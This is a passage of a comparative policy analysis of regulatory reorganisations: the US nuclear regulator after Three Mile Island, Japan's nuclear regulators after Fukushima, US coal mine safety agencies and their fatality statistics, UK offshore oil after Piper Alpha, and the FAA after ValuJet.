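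President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Kemeny Commission (1979) acknowledged that Congress had meant to separate the regulators from the promoters of nuclear power. But it found evidence that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, including some key officials below the top level, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

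The commission saw the AEC's attitude in the NRC's reluctance to apply new safety standards to plants already licensed. It found no sign that anyone had systematically considered improving older plants before the accident. It also criticised the NRC's handling of "generic" problems, those that affected several plants. Once staff labelled a problem generic, a company could get its licence without solving it, and the label could become a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. Three Mile Island's damaged reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident with several safety issues unresolved. Two NRC offices shared responsibility for the reactor.

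Inspection was no better. Many inspectors didn't understand what they were supposed to do because their manual was so long. They often relied on the companies' own records, and the NRC made little use of its limited power to impose fines. Some inspectors struggled to interest their superiors in serious problems. One of them, James Creswell, had spent more than a year raising concerns about Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open there too, and operators had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. Creswell finally got a meeting with two NRC commissioners less than a week before the Pennsylvania accident.

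Joseph Hendrie, who chaired the NRC at the time, is the clearest example of continuity in leadership between the AEC and the NRC. In 1972, as a senior safety official at the AEC, he considered a colleague's proposal to stop accepting a type of small reactor containment. Hendrie saw advantages in the idea but warned that reversing an established policy could mean the end of nuclear power. All six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had containments of this general type.

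Still, the commission's evidence doesn't show that inherited attitudes caused most of the NRC's failures. The unreadable manual was a result of bad management, regardless of its writers' views on nuclear power. Some of the other weaknesses lay in inherited rules, which a new recruit with no loyalty to the industry would also have applied. For example, licence applicants had to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two systems failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island.

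The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980. Rogovin's team thought that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were failures of management, not equipment, and that the NRC as then organised couldn't run an adequate national safety programme. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, adds that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. It hadn't considered most of them important, given the way it licensed reactors, so better information alone would not have been enough.

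### What changed after 1979

Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission wanted someone from outside the NRC who would be free to reorganise it and bring in new staff. Carter kept the five commissioners but replaced Hendrie as chairman with John Ahearne, already one of the five. In 1980 he gave the chairman more control over the staff and the power to act alone in an emergency. The NRC kept its name, its boundaries and most of its people.

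The NRC's oversight practice nevertheless changed more in the two years after the accident than it seems to have in the four years after the split. The agency stopped granting operating licences while it studied what had gone wrong. The official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024), dates the end of this pause to 1980, when the NRC allowed low-power testing in February and full-power operation in August.

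The NRC published an action plan in May 1980 and revised it that August, according to its *Section 1. TMI Action Plan Items*. In November it issued detailed requirements and applied many of them to plants already running, which the Kemeny Commission had accused it of avoiding. Control rooms, for example, had to have a reliable indicator of whether a relief valve was open, and each shift an adviser with engineering training.

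Resident inspectors, who work full time at a plant, let the NRC see conditions for itself instead of relying on company records. By June 1980 it had placed senior resident inspectors at every plant that was about to receive an operating licence. By December it had filled 94% of the programme's target posts, about as many as it thought it could keep filled, given normal turnover (NRC's *Task I.B.2*). But the NRC had authorised the programme in 1977, so the accident only sped it up. The staffing figure also doesn't measure whether managers listened to the inspectors.

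In 1980, Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 a day for each violation. As with the offshore regulator, new powers and an outside inquiry explain most of the visible changes at least as well as the earlier split does. The split may still have helped, because a regulator that also had to promote nuclear power might have found it harder to stop licensing reactors for most of a year.

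The stricter approach didn't last in every respect. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency became less burdensome. Three years later, NRC staff suspected that reactor parts at the Davis-Besse plant were cracking and prepared an order to shut it by the end of 2001, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

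The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that a wish to limit the company's costs had largely driven the decision to wait. The NRC's chairman rejected this conclusion. Few of the AEC's staff can have remained 27 years after the split, so pressure from politicians and companies, which the split had not removed, is a more likely explanation than inherited attitudes.

### The reorganisation ordered in 2025

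On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise, this time because he considered it too strict. He argued that it had tried to protect Americans from very remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. He told it to cut staff overall, though some offices could grow, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026, and to reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation does some harm.

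Part of this had begun earlier, when Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to adopt a mission statement that took account of the benefits of nuclear power. Neither change makes the NRC an owner or developer of reactors, as the AEC was, but together they bring back some of the AEC's duty to avoid holding back the industry. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason based on his conduct. Commissioners who expect dismissal may pay closer attention to what the president wants, whatever the agency's formal structure.

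Reviews have become faster. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27, which could reflect less wasted time or less scrutiny. The change also can't be attributed to the reorganisation alone, since most of the review took place before or soon after Trump's order. The new regulations will probably matter more than the new structure, but nobody can judge them properly until the NRC has applied them to a range of plants.

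### Japan's first attempt

On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, used steel buckets to pour uranium solution into a tank that wasn't designed for it. They put in too much and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. At the time, one part of government regulated fuel plants like this one and another regulated nuclear power stations.

In January 2001, as part of a wider reform of ministries, the government gave most of this work to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. NISA had a new name and a wider remit, but its staff depended on the same ministry for their careers. Japanese officials usually change posts every few years, so someone who inspected reactors at NISA might next have a job promoting them.

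NISA's first big test came from an engineer who told the government in 2000 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, was hiding damage at its reactors. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public didn't hear about the matter until August 2002, when NISA announced 29 suspected cases of false records. TEPCO then had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks by April 2003. So NISA had some power once a scandal was public, but this one had taken two years to become public.

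In later years NISA sometimes promoted nuclear power itself. Power companies revealed in 2011 that its officials had asked them to fill public meetings with supporters. After Japan adopted tougher earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked companies to check their existing reactors against them, but it had no clear legal power to require improvements. TEPCO hadn't finished the work when an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

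A year later, most criticism of NISA focused on its lack of independence from the ministry (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Parliament had meanwhile set up a ten-member inquiry that included scientists, lawyers, doctors and a local resident. The members held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants and 12 affected towns. They concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). They also concluded that long-standing collusion had created the conditions for an avoidable disaster (Scientific American, *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*).

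The strongest evidence concerned what NISA knew. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. NISA had also learned of measures that the NRC ordered at American plants after the September 2001 attacks, to keep reactors cool if large parts of a plant were lost. NISA didn't pass these measures on to Japanese companies, and the inquiry thought they might have prevented the accident.

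The members doubted that another reorganisation would be enough. They warned that new names and new people wouldn't solve the problem and demanded an "essential transformation process" (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*). NISA's record supports the warning about new names. It is weaker evidence against separating regulators from promoters, because the government had never really separated the two.

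### The second attempt and the no-return rule

Japan's cabinet decided in August 2011 to take nuclear regulation away from the economy ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. In *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, Katsuta and Suzuki (2020) consider the NRA's independence the most important of the structural reforms.

The NRA belongs to the Ministry of the Environment, but the minister can't give it instructions on its decisions. It has five commissioners, who run the agency and must be approved by parliament. The Monkey Cage's *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Politics in Japan, Part 2* (2013) compares the NRA's creation with the reorganisation of the American offshore regulator and points out that even the NRA's office was in Roppongi, a Tokyo district away from almost all other government agencies. *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, a conference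 paper on why the NRA became so independent, notes that nuclear regulators tend to have less independence and power than regulators in other industries.

Many of the NRA's staff came from NISA. To stop them from regulating with their next job in mind, parliament added a no-return rule that bars staff from transferring back to government bodies that promote nuclear power. The law allowed exceptions for compelling reasons during the first five years. In 2014 the NRA absorbed a separate body of technical specialists who had supported NISA, which gave it more expertise but also more inherited staff.

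The rule addresses one cause of capture that Barkow identified, the hope of a future job, although here the job would be in a ministry instead of a company. It doesn't change what staff learned in their old jobs, whom they know or how they think about risk.

Parliament also gave the NRA the power, which NISA had lacked, to apply new standards to old plants. Companies couldn't run reactors that didn't meet them. The NRA finalised its new standards in July 2013 and began reviewing the country's idle reactors against them (Vivoda and Graetz, 2015).

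The NRA had unusual leverage because Japan's reactors were already idle. A regulator that wants to shut a working plant has to justify the cost and may have to fight the company in court. Japanese companies instead lost money on their idle plants until they satisfied the NRA. Even a weaker regulator would have had some of this leverage.

### How the NRA has used its powers

Japan had 54 commercial reactors before the disaster. The first restart under the new standards was in August 2015, and only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. The NRA's individual decisions are better evidence of its strictness than the number of restarts, because courts blocked some reactors, local governors delayed others, and companies closed many old ones that would have cost too much to improve.

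- **Anti-terrorism works.** The standards require an emergency control centre that could keep a reactor under control after an attack, for example with an aircraft. In 2015 the NRA gave companies more time by starting the five-year deadline later, when it approved a plant's detailed construction plans. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadline again. Kyushu Electric therefore had to shut a reactor at Sendai in March 2020, although it had been running normally, and couldn't restart it until November.
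- **Security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.** TEPCO owns this plant, the largest in the world by capacity. A worker had entered its control room with a colleague's pass, and equipment to detect intruders had been broken for long periods. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban in December 2023.
- **Tsuruga 2.** In November 2024 the NRA refused to approve this reactor because its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, couldn't rule out an active fault underneath it. The review had taken nine years, partly because the company had altered geological records. This was the NRA's first refusal of a restart.

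The Sendai decision is perhaps the most revealing of these. The NRA enforced a deadline even though the company had nearly finished the work, there was no particular threat, and the shutdown was expensive and inconvenient for the industry and the government. NISA had let improvements at older plants wait for years.

In twelve years, the NRA issued one refusal and approved 17 reactors. As with England's high-rise buildings, the count of refusals doesn't show how many of the weakest candidates companies had withdrawn or never submitted, or how often reviewers made companies raise their estimates of earthquakes and tsunamis before approving a plant.

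Some reviews have remained slow and demanding. The NRA approved Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, in July 2025, twelve years after the company applied. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since the disaster. That month the NRA halted its review of two reactors at Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, after Chubu Electric admitted that staff might have selected earthquake data improperly. The company had told the NRA that its estimates of ground shaking were representative, but it appears to have chosen them in a way that understated the danger.

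The Hamaoka case counts both for and against the NRA. The agency reacted firmly, but an outsider had tipped it off, and its own reviewers had earlier accepted much of the company's work on earthquakes. The Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for a similar dependence on the industry's records. An independent regulator can still miss a problem if the companies it regulates supply most of its information.

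### The case that practice changed

Koppenborg (2023), in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, argues that the NRA resisted capture. In her account, nuclear regulation shifted from serving the industry to imposing requirements on it, which raised power companies' spending on safety. The NRA also extended the emergency planning zone around each plant from about 10 kilometres to 30, which brought in many more towns. Koppenborg sees this as a second, indirect way the reforms raised the cost of nuclear power.

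Companies rarely spend large sums to satisfy a regulator that they expect to overlook violations, so the evidence on costs suggests that they expected enforcement. That evidence alone can't show that reactors are safer or that the new structure caused the change. The effect of structure is hard to isolate because Parliament gave the NRA independence and new powers at the same time, while the public was still angry about the disaster. But if public anger alone had made the NRA strict, that strictness should have faded as attention moved elsewhere, and the Tsuruga refusal came more than thirteen years after the meltdowns.

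The persistence is more impressive given the political pressure on the NRA. Governments from late 2012 onwards wanted reactors to restart. *Contradictions in Pursuing Independence and Legitimacy Under Pressure*, another conference paper, describes how they pressed the NRA to weaken its standards, while citizens' groups challenged how it made decisions and the quality of its regulation.

### The sceptics and the limit on reactor lifetimes

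Some critics think the NRA is strict in the wrong way. A ten-year follow-up inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets a list of tasks and treats a plant as safe once the company has completed them. In the alternative, which the inquiry associates with the NRC, the regulator sets a goal, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and the company decides how to meet it.

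The NRC hasn't always deserved that reputation. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission complained that its vast body of regulations led companies to concentrate on meeting requirements instead of thinking about safety. Setting goals also has a weakness, because the regulator needs enough expertise to tell whether a company's method will work. The commission's criticism matters because the number of shutdowns and refusals could rise even while companies were learning to do only what the rules required.

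Emergency planning is another gap. The NRA sets guidelines for evacuation, but local governments write the plans, and the NRA doesn't approve them before a reactor restarts. A plant can therefore pass its safety review even if the surrounding towns couldn't evacuate in time.

The most serious challenge to the NRA's independence concerns old reactors. In 2012 parliament limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20. In 2023 it changed the law so that companies can exclude from the limit time when a reactor was shut for reasons such as safety reviews and court orders. A reactor that started up in 1985 and stood idle for ten years while the NRA reviewed it could now run until 2055 instead of 2045. The economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power, now decides on extensions. The change took full effect in June 2025.

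How the change came about troubled critics as much as its content. In December 2022 an anti-nuclear group published evidence that NRA staff had privately discussed the change with the economy ministry. The NRA confirmed that they had met seven times, beginning in July, before the commissioners had told staff to work on the question. That same July, former economy ministry officials had taken the top three posts on the NRA's staff. The rule against returning to the ministry doesn't stop people from keeping in touch with it.

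In February 2023 four of the five commissioners voted for the plan. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist responsible for reviewing earthquake risks, voted against it because no new scientific or technical finding justified the change. An open split on such an important decision was unusual.

In its defence, the NRA says it has considered the length of a reactor's life a matter for politicians since at least 2020. Its own job is to check whether ageing reactors are safe, and it must now approve a plan for managing the effects of age when a reactor has run for 30 years and at least every ten years after that. A reactor that fails the NRA's checks can't keep running, whatever the ministry decides. This division of work is reasonable in principle. But unlike the old limit, which didn't depend on anyone's judgement, it relies on the NRA to refuse a company that has the ministry's support.

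### Comparing the three reorganisations

| | NRC, 1975 | NISA, 2001 | NRA, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | The AEC's existing powers over licences and inspections; much higher fines from 1980 | Wider remit than earlier regulators, but no clear power to make old plants meet new standards | Can apply new standards to old plants and keep them shut until they comply |
| Staff | The AEC's regulators | Officials who could return to promoting nuclear power | Many from NISA, with a rule against returning to promotion |
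| Parent body | None | The ministry that promoted nuclear power | The Ministry of the Environment, which can't direct its decisions |
| Later conduct | Slow to improve old plants until 1979, then stricter; some later leniency | Acted after scandals but let known dangers remain | Long reviews, forced shutdowns and one refusal; accepted looser limits on reactor lifetimes |

The NRC had no parent ministry and no duty to promote nuclear power, yet the Kemeny Commission found that it still favoured the industry. Separation alone therefore wasn't enough to change how it regulated. The NRA's clearest advantages over the early NRC were that it had power over old plants from the start and that almost every reactor needed its permission to restart. The no-return rule probably helped too, but we can't tell from Japan's experience how much, because the rule came in alongside those advantages.

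## Accident records in mining, offshore oil, aviation and dams

Nuclear disasters are too rare to be a useful measure of a regulator, but coal miners die at work every year, so mining has a much fuller record. The death rate in American coal mining fell fastest after a 1969 law gave the existing regulator stronger powers. It didn't fall any faster after the government moved the inspectors into a separate agency and then into another department.

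The other records are harder to interpret. Britain's offshore oil industry has had no second disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since a new regulator took over in 1991, but new rules took effect at about the same time. In 1996 Congress told the US aviation regulator to stop promoting the industry, but this instruction seems to have changed little. Brazil's new mining agency was seven weeks old when a dam collapsed and killed 270 people.

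### One new law and two new agencies for American coal

For most of the twentieth century, the Interior Department's Bureau of Mines both oversaw the safety of American miners and helped develop the country's mineral resources. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, its inspectors had no right to enter a coal mine until 1941. A 1952 law required yearly inspections of some underground mines, but companies still paid no fine for breaking a safety standard.

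In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and at the end of 1969 Congress passed a much tougher law. It required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine, with a fine for every violation. Congress left enforcement with the Bureau of Mines, an existing regulator with a dual mandate, which applied the new law for about three years.

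In 1973 the Interior Secretary moved the mine inspectors into a new Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA), still within the Interior Department, to avoid any appearance of a conflict between enforcing safety and developing minerals. On 9 March 1976 an explosion killed 15 miners at the Scotia mine in Kentucky, and a second explosion two days later killed 11 more people, three of them federal inspectors. Investigators blamed a spark from electrical equipment, possibly a locomotive, that ignited methane in a badly ventilated part of the mine (ExploreKYHistory's *Scotia Mine Disaster*). Inspectors had repeatedly found ventilation violations there, but their penalties hadn't ended them.

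Congress responded with the Mine Act of 1977, which moved the inspectors to the Department of Labor and renamed their agency the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The move was one of the most disputed parts of the bill, according to the Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*. The changes took effect on 9 March 1978, exactly two years after the first Scotia explosion, as the head of MSHA recalled in Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA's Main Celebrates Agency's Progress* (2016).

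The Act also required companies to train miners and provide rescue teams, and it gave miners more protection from retaliation. It extended the rule of four inspections a year, which had covered underground coal mines since 1969, to all underground mines. For coal, then, the 1977 changes altered the law less than the 1969 changes did, and altered the regulator's structure more.

### What the death rates show

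MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists the number of workers and deaths in each year. The table shows deaths per 100,000 workers, calculated from those figures, at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Who enforced the law | Rate at start | Rate at end | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1969 | Bureau of Mines, with weak powers | 133 | 152 | up 1% |
| 1969–1972 | Bureau of Mines, with the 1969 law | 152 | 96 | down 14% |
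| 1972–1977 | MESA, from 1973 | 96 | 59 | down 9% |
| 1977–1981 | MSHA, from March 1978 | 59 | 61 | up 1% |
| 1981–1990 | MSHA | 61 | 39 | down 5% |

The rate fell fastest before anyone reorganised the regulator. By 1973 it had halved from its 1966 to 1969 average of 175. That average is a fairer starting point than 1968, when the Farmington explosion helped push the rate up to 231, because starting from 1968 would make the 1969 law look better than it should. Feldman (2011), in *Regulations at Work*, a chapter published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the rate halved within four years of the law, but the fall from the 1969 rate was 43%.

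These figures have some flaws. MSHA's series began to include office workers in 1973. They rarely die in mining accidents, so the rate would have fallen slightly even if mines had been no safer. The rate for 1978 was only 41, partly because many miners were on strike for the first part of the year but still counted as workers. Some of the rise in 1979 was therefore a return to normal working.

Better evidence that the 1969 law mattered comes from Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?* They used an interrupted time series, which asks whether a trend changes when a law takes effect. In its simplest form, the method fits an equation like this to the yearly death rates:

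rate = a + b × year + c × (1 after the law, 0 before) + d × (years since the law)

Here b is the trend in the death rate before the law. A negative c means that the rate dropped suddenly with the law, and a negative d means that it then fell faster than before. Lewis-Beck and Alford tested the laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 together and found that those of 1941 and 1969 had significantly reduced the death rate.

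All three laws left enforcement with the Bureau of Mines, so if the study is right, Congress twice made mines safer without reorganising the regulator. The 1969 result is more convincing than the 1941 one. The 1941 law gave inspectors the right to enter mines but set no safety standards, and Feldman attributes the big improvement of the late 1940s to mines using more machinery and fewer explosives. Similar influences could also have affected the rate after 1969.

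The same method could not easily isolate the effect of creating MESA, because it came only four years after the 1969 law. The law took time to work because inspectors had to learn the new standards and companies had to buy equipment. MESA made no visible difference if the law took eight years to reach its full effect, but it may have kept the improvement going if the law's effect would have run out after four.

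Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981*, looked at underground and surface mines separately. Surface mines are usually safer, so a shift towards them can lower the overall death rate even if neither kind of mine improves. After the 1969 law, the death rate fell in both kinds, but it rose in both from 1979 until at least mid-1982.

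Weeks and Fox argued that this was a bad time to relax safety policy. But the rise began two years before President Reagan took office, so his administration's policies can't explain all of it. It also began in the first full year after the move to the Department of Labor. Few people would blame the move for the rise, but anyone who credits MESA with the fall before 1977 based only on the dates would also have to blame MSHA for the rise.

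### Fines and inspections

Fines rose from about $100,000 in 1970 to $4.7 million in 1974 and more than $8.5 million in 1976, much more steeply than the change in the regulator's structure can explain. The 1970 figure was bound to be low because the Bureau of Mines was still setting up the new system of fines. MESA may have been stricter than the bureau would have been, but nobody can tell from the totals, because the 1969 law required fines that had not existed before.

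*Government regulation of occupational safety* (Boden, 1985) covers 535 underground coal mines from 1973 to 1975. The Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA) employed their inspectors for nearly the whole period. Boden's estimates imply that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. A government could have funded the extra inspections without changing the agency.

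Other economists are less sure that inspections save lives. Some of them later tried more than 200 versions of a statistical model of underground mines, and most showed no significant effect from MSHA's activities. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* goes further and argues that there is no reliable evidence that the 1977 Act made mines safer. Death rates support this for the first few years, but they don't rule out a slower effect, since the rate fell by more than a third between 1981 and 1990.

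Short-term figures can't settle the argument either, because only 20 to 40 miners die in a typical year and chance can easily hide a real effect or create a false one. In MSHA's totals for all mines, inspection hours per mine fell from 48 in 2019 to 39 in 2021, and the rate of fatal injuries rose by about 31%. By 2025 inspection hours had risen only to 41 per mine, but the fatality rate had dropped below its 2019 level.

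The Scotia explosions also show that a disaster can be a poor guide to safety across an industry. Even with the deaths at Scotia, the coal industry's death rate in 1976 was 64 per 100,000, the lowest since the official series began in 1900. Congress replaced MESA after this record low, though it had good reasons to act, because inspectors had failed to make a dangerous mine safe.

### Upper Big Branch and the old faults

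By 2010, mine inspectors had spent 37 years working apart from the officials who promoted mining. On 5 April that year, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in the worst American coal disaster in nearly 40 years. Investigators found that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had broken basic safety rules. Its managers had also warned foremen when inspectors were coming, kept hazards out of the official records and intimidated miners who might have reported them.

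In its internal review, MSHA (2012) found serious failures of its own. Its inspectors had carried out six regular inspections of the mine in the previous 18 months but missed some areas each time. On four visits to one tunnel, they failed to notice that the company hadn't installed the extra roof supports its plan required. A roof fall there later restricted airflow and allowed methane to build up.

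In those 18 months, MSHA inspectors cited the mine for 684 violations and proposed more than $1.3 million in fines. In fiscal 2009, the mine received more citations and orders of one serious type than any other in the country. But the inspectors didn't refer eight violations to headquarters for possible treatment as "flagrant", which can bring much higher fines, and they skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules. An error in a computer program also stopped MSHA from identifying the mine as a candidate for its powers against repeat offenders.

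Most of the causes of MSHA's inspection failures at Upper Big Branch had little to do with a conflict of interest. Budget cuts before 2006 had driven out experienced inspectors. MSHA then hired replacements, but training takes about two years, and some of the trainers hadn't finished their own. The most experienced lead inspector at the mine had been with MSHA for 52 months. Inspectors also had to follow more written instructions than anyone could remember, a problem the Kemeny Commission had found among nuclear inspectors in 1979.

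MSHA's reviewers concluded that their colleagues' failures hadn't caused the explosion. The Labor Secretary had asked four outside experts for a second opinion, and they thought this understated what inspectors could have done. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) accepted that the company was to blame but concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. Inspectors couldn't have stopped the first spark, but they could have insisted on the roof supports and made the company clean up the coal dust or cover it with crushed rock, which stops it from exploding. The dust was easy to see, so Massey couldn't have hidden it.

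The panel's most worrying finding was that reviews of MSHA's enforcement after five other mine accidents between 2001 and 2007 had already identified many of the same problems. All five reviews found incomplete inspections, poor supervision and a failure to notice when companies departed from their approved plans. Each recommended more training, better guidance and better management, and the panel feared that the new recommendations would work no better.

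The panel doubted that MSHA could solve the problem with more inspectors or longer manuals. A mine inspector may have to check several hundred items, and the list grows after each disaster. Inexperienced inspectors may concentrate on faults that are easy to see and miss dangerous ones that take time to find. The panel wanted independent experts to consider bigger changes, such as making companies collect more of the safety data and sending inspectors more often to the riskiest mines, neither of which depends on MSHA's parent department.

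MSHA did make one structural change in June 2011, when it split the district that included Upper Big Branch in two. By April 2013 it had also made more than half of the 100 internal changes reviewers had recommended, according to a government audit described in Claims Journal's *Audit* (2013), and the auditors expected it to complete the other 44. That is a better record than the offshore regulator had three years after the Gulf spill. But that record covers only completed tasks, and the same faults had returned after changes prompted by earlier reviews.

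The industry's death rate fell by 61% from 2010 to 2011, which was mostly a return to its 2009 level. If Congress had abolished MSHA in the summer of 2010, its successor could have claimed credit for the fall. Mines may also become more careful after a disaster nearby. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that accident rates fell at other mines in the same state after a disaster. Frightened managers and busier inspectors could both contribute to such a fall, even if the government left the regulator unchanged.

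### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and caught fire. Workers on the night shift had started the pump without knowing that the day shift had removed one of its safety valves for maintenance. The explosions and fire killed 167 people, including two crew members of a rescue boat.

The Department of Energy was then responsible both for getting oil out of the North Sea and for the safety of the platforms. A government committee had reviewed this arrangement in 1980. Most members wanted to keep it, but two trade unionists wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated most workplaces on land, to take over. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, agreed with the dissenters. He wrote in his 1990 report that the department's inspection of the platform in June 1988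 had been too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

The HSE took over in April 1991 and took on inspectors from the old regulator. This was a transfer to an existing regulator, like the one that moved American savings banks to established supervisors. The HSE had useful experience with the most dangerous chemical plants on land, whose operators had been required since the 1980s to write reports explaining how they would prevent a major accident.

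Cullen wanted a similar system offshore, based on a document called a safety case. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a platform had the equipment that the rules listed. Now a company had to identify what could go wrong on its platform, show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and get the HSE to accept the case. The regulations came into force in 1993, and after November 1995 no existing platform could operate without an accepted case. Companies also had to fit valves that could cut off gas pipelines like those that had fed the fire on Piper Alpha.

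It is hard to say whether platforms became safer because the HSE took over or because of the new safety-case duties. The Department of Energy could have enforced those duties too, although Cullen doubted its ability to do so. Norway, a rough comparison, adopted a similar approach in the 1980s but kept safety and the management of oil resources in one directorate until 2004. So a country could regulate this way without first splitting its regulator, though Norway's directorate did answer to separate ministries for safety and resources.

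The data on gas leaks can't settle the question. Cullen recommended a database of leaks, but the HSE only began keeping one in October 1992, after it had taken over, and no equally good series exists for earlier years. Serious leaks became much less common between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, but by then the HSE and the industry were running campaigns to reduce them. Leaks also rose again under the same regulator, from 61 major and significant leaks counted by the HSE in 2008–09 to 85 the following year. Over the same two years, the rate of deaths and major injuries rose from 106 to 192 per 100,000 workers.

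These injury figures cover only part of the danger of working offshore because they leave out helicopter flights, which the aviation regulator oversees. In April 2009 a helicopter carrying workers back from a platform crashed off the Scottish coast, killing all 16 people on board. The HSE's figures for that year include no deaths.

Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck, the best-known critics of the new system, argued in *Paying for the Piper* (1996) that oil companies had kept much of their control over safety. Each company wrote its own safety case, and the HSE often lacked the information to challenge it. Companies were also cutting costs and resisting trade unions, so workers had little power to object. Woolfson, Foster and Beck also distrusted the injury figures, because many workers were contractors, who feared that companies wouldn't invite them back if they reported an accident.

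Their criticism suggests that a fall in reported injuries is weak evidence, especially for minor injuries, which workers can hide more easily than deaths. It doesn't show that the old regulator was as good. When the HSE inspected about 100 offshore installations from 2004 to 2007, it found important equipment in poor condition on many of them, although all had accepted safety cases. This counts against the companies but in the HSE's favour, because it looked for the problems and published what it found.

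Moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy to the HSE probably improved oversight, because the HSE had more relevant expertise and no responsibility for oil production. The absence of another disaster as large as Piper Alpha is weak evidence of this, since disasters of that size were also rare before 1988.

### American aviation after ValuJet

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed oxygen generators in the cargo hold without making them safe, and they started the fire. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, blamed the contractor, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA hadn't required smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of this kind, although the board had recommended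 them years earlier.

Critics said the FAA had been too gentle with ValuJet because it had to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In October 1996 Congress took the word "promoting" out of the FAA's statutory goals and made safety its highest priority. This was a cleaner test of the effect of a dual mandate than splitting the agency would have been, because the staff, budget and organisation stayed the same.

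The congressional committee that settled the final text of the law wrote that it wanted to address a public perception that promoting aviation might conflict with safety, and that it didn't intend to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. Another part of the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation. The theory that reorganisation is largely ceremonial would predict something like this, though lawmakers are rarely so open about it.

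Other changes after the crash were more substantial. In 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to fit smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in cargo holds and introduced a new system for inspecting airlines. Around the same time, it began working with the industry to find and remove the most common causes of fatal accidents. American airlines then became very safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, none of their passenger flights had an accident that killed more than one person. Better cockpit warnings, training and analysis of flight data are more likely causes than the deletion of the word.

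The FAA's treatment of companies changed less. In 2003 it started a programme that treated airlines as its customers. In 2008 two of its inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that had missed compulsory checks for cracks. The FAA had long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its work, and from 2009 an in-house unit at Boeing certified much of the company's aircraft design on the FAA's behalf.

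The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was climbing too steeply. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

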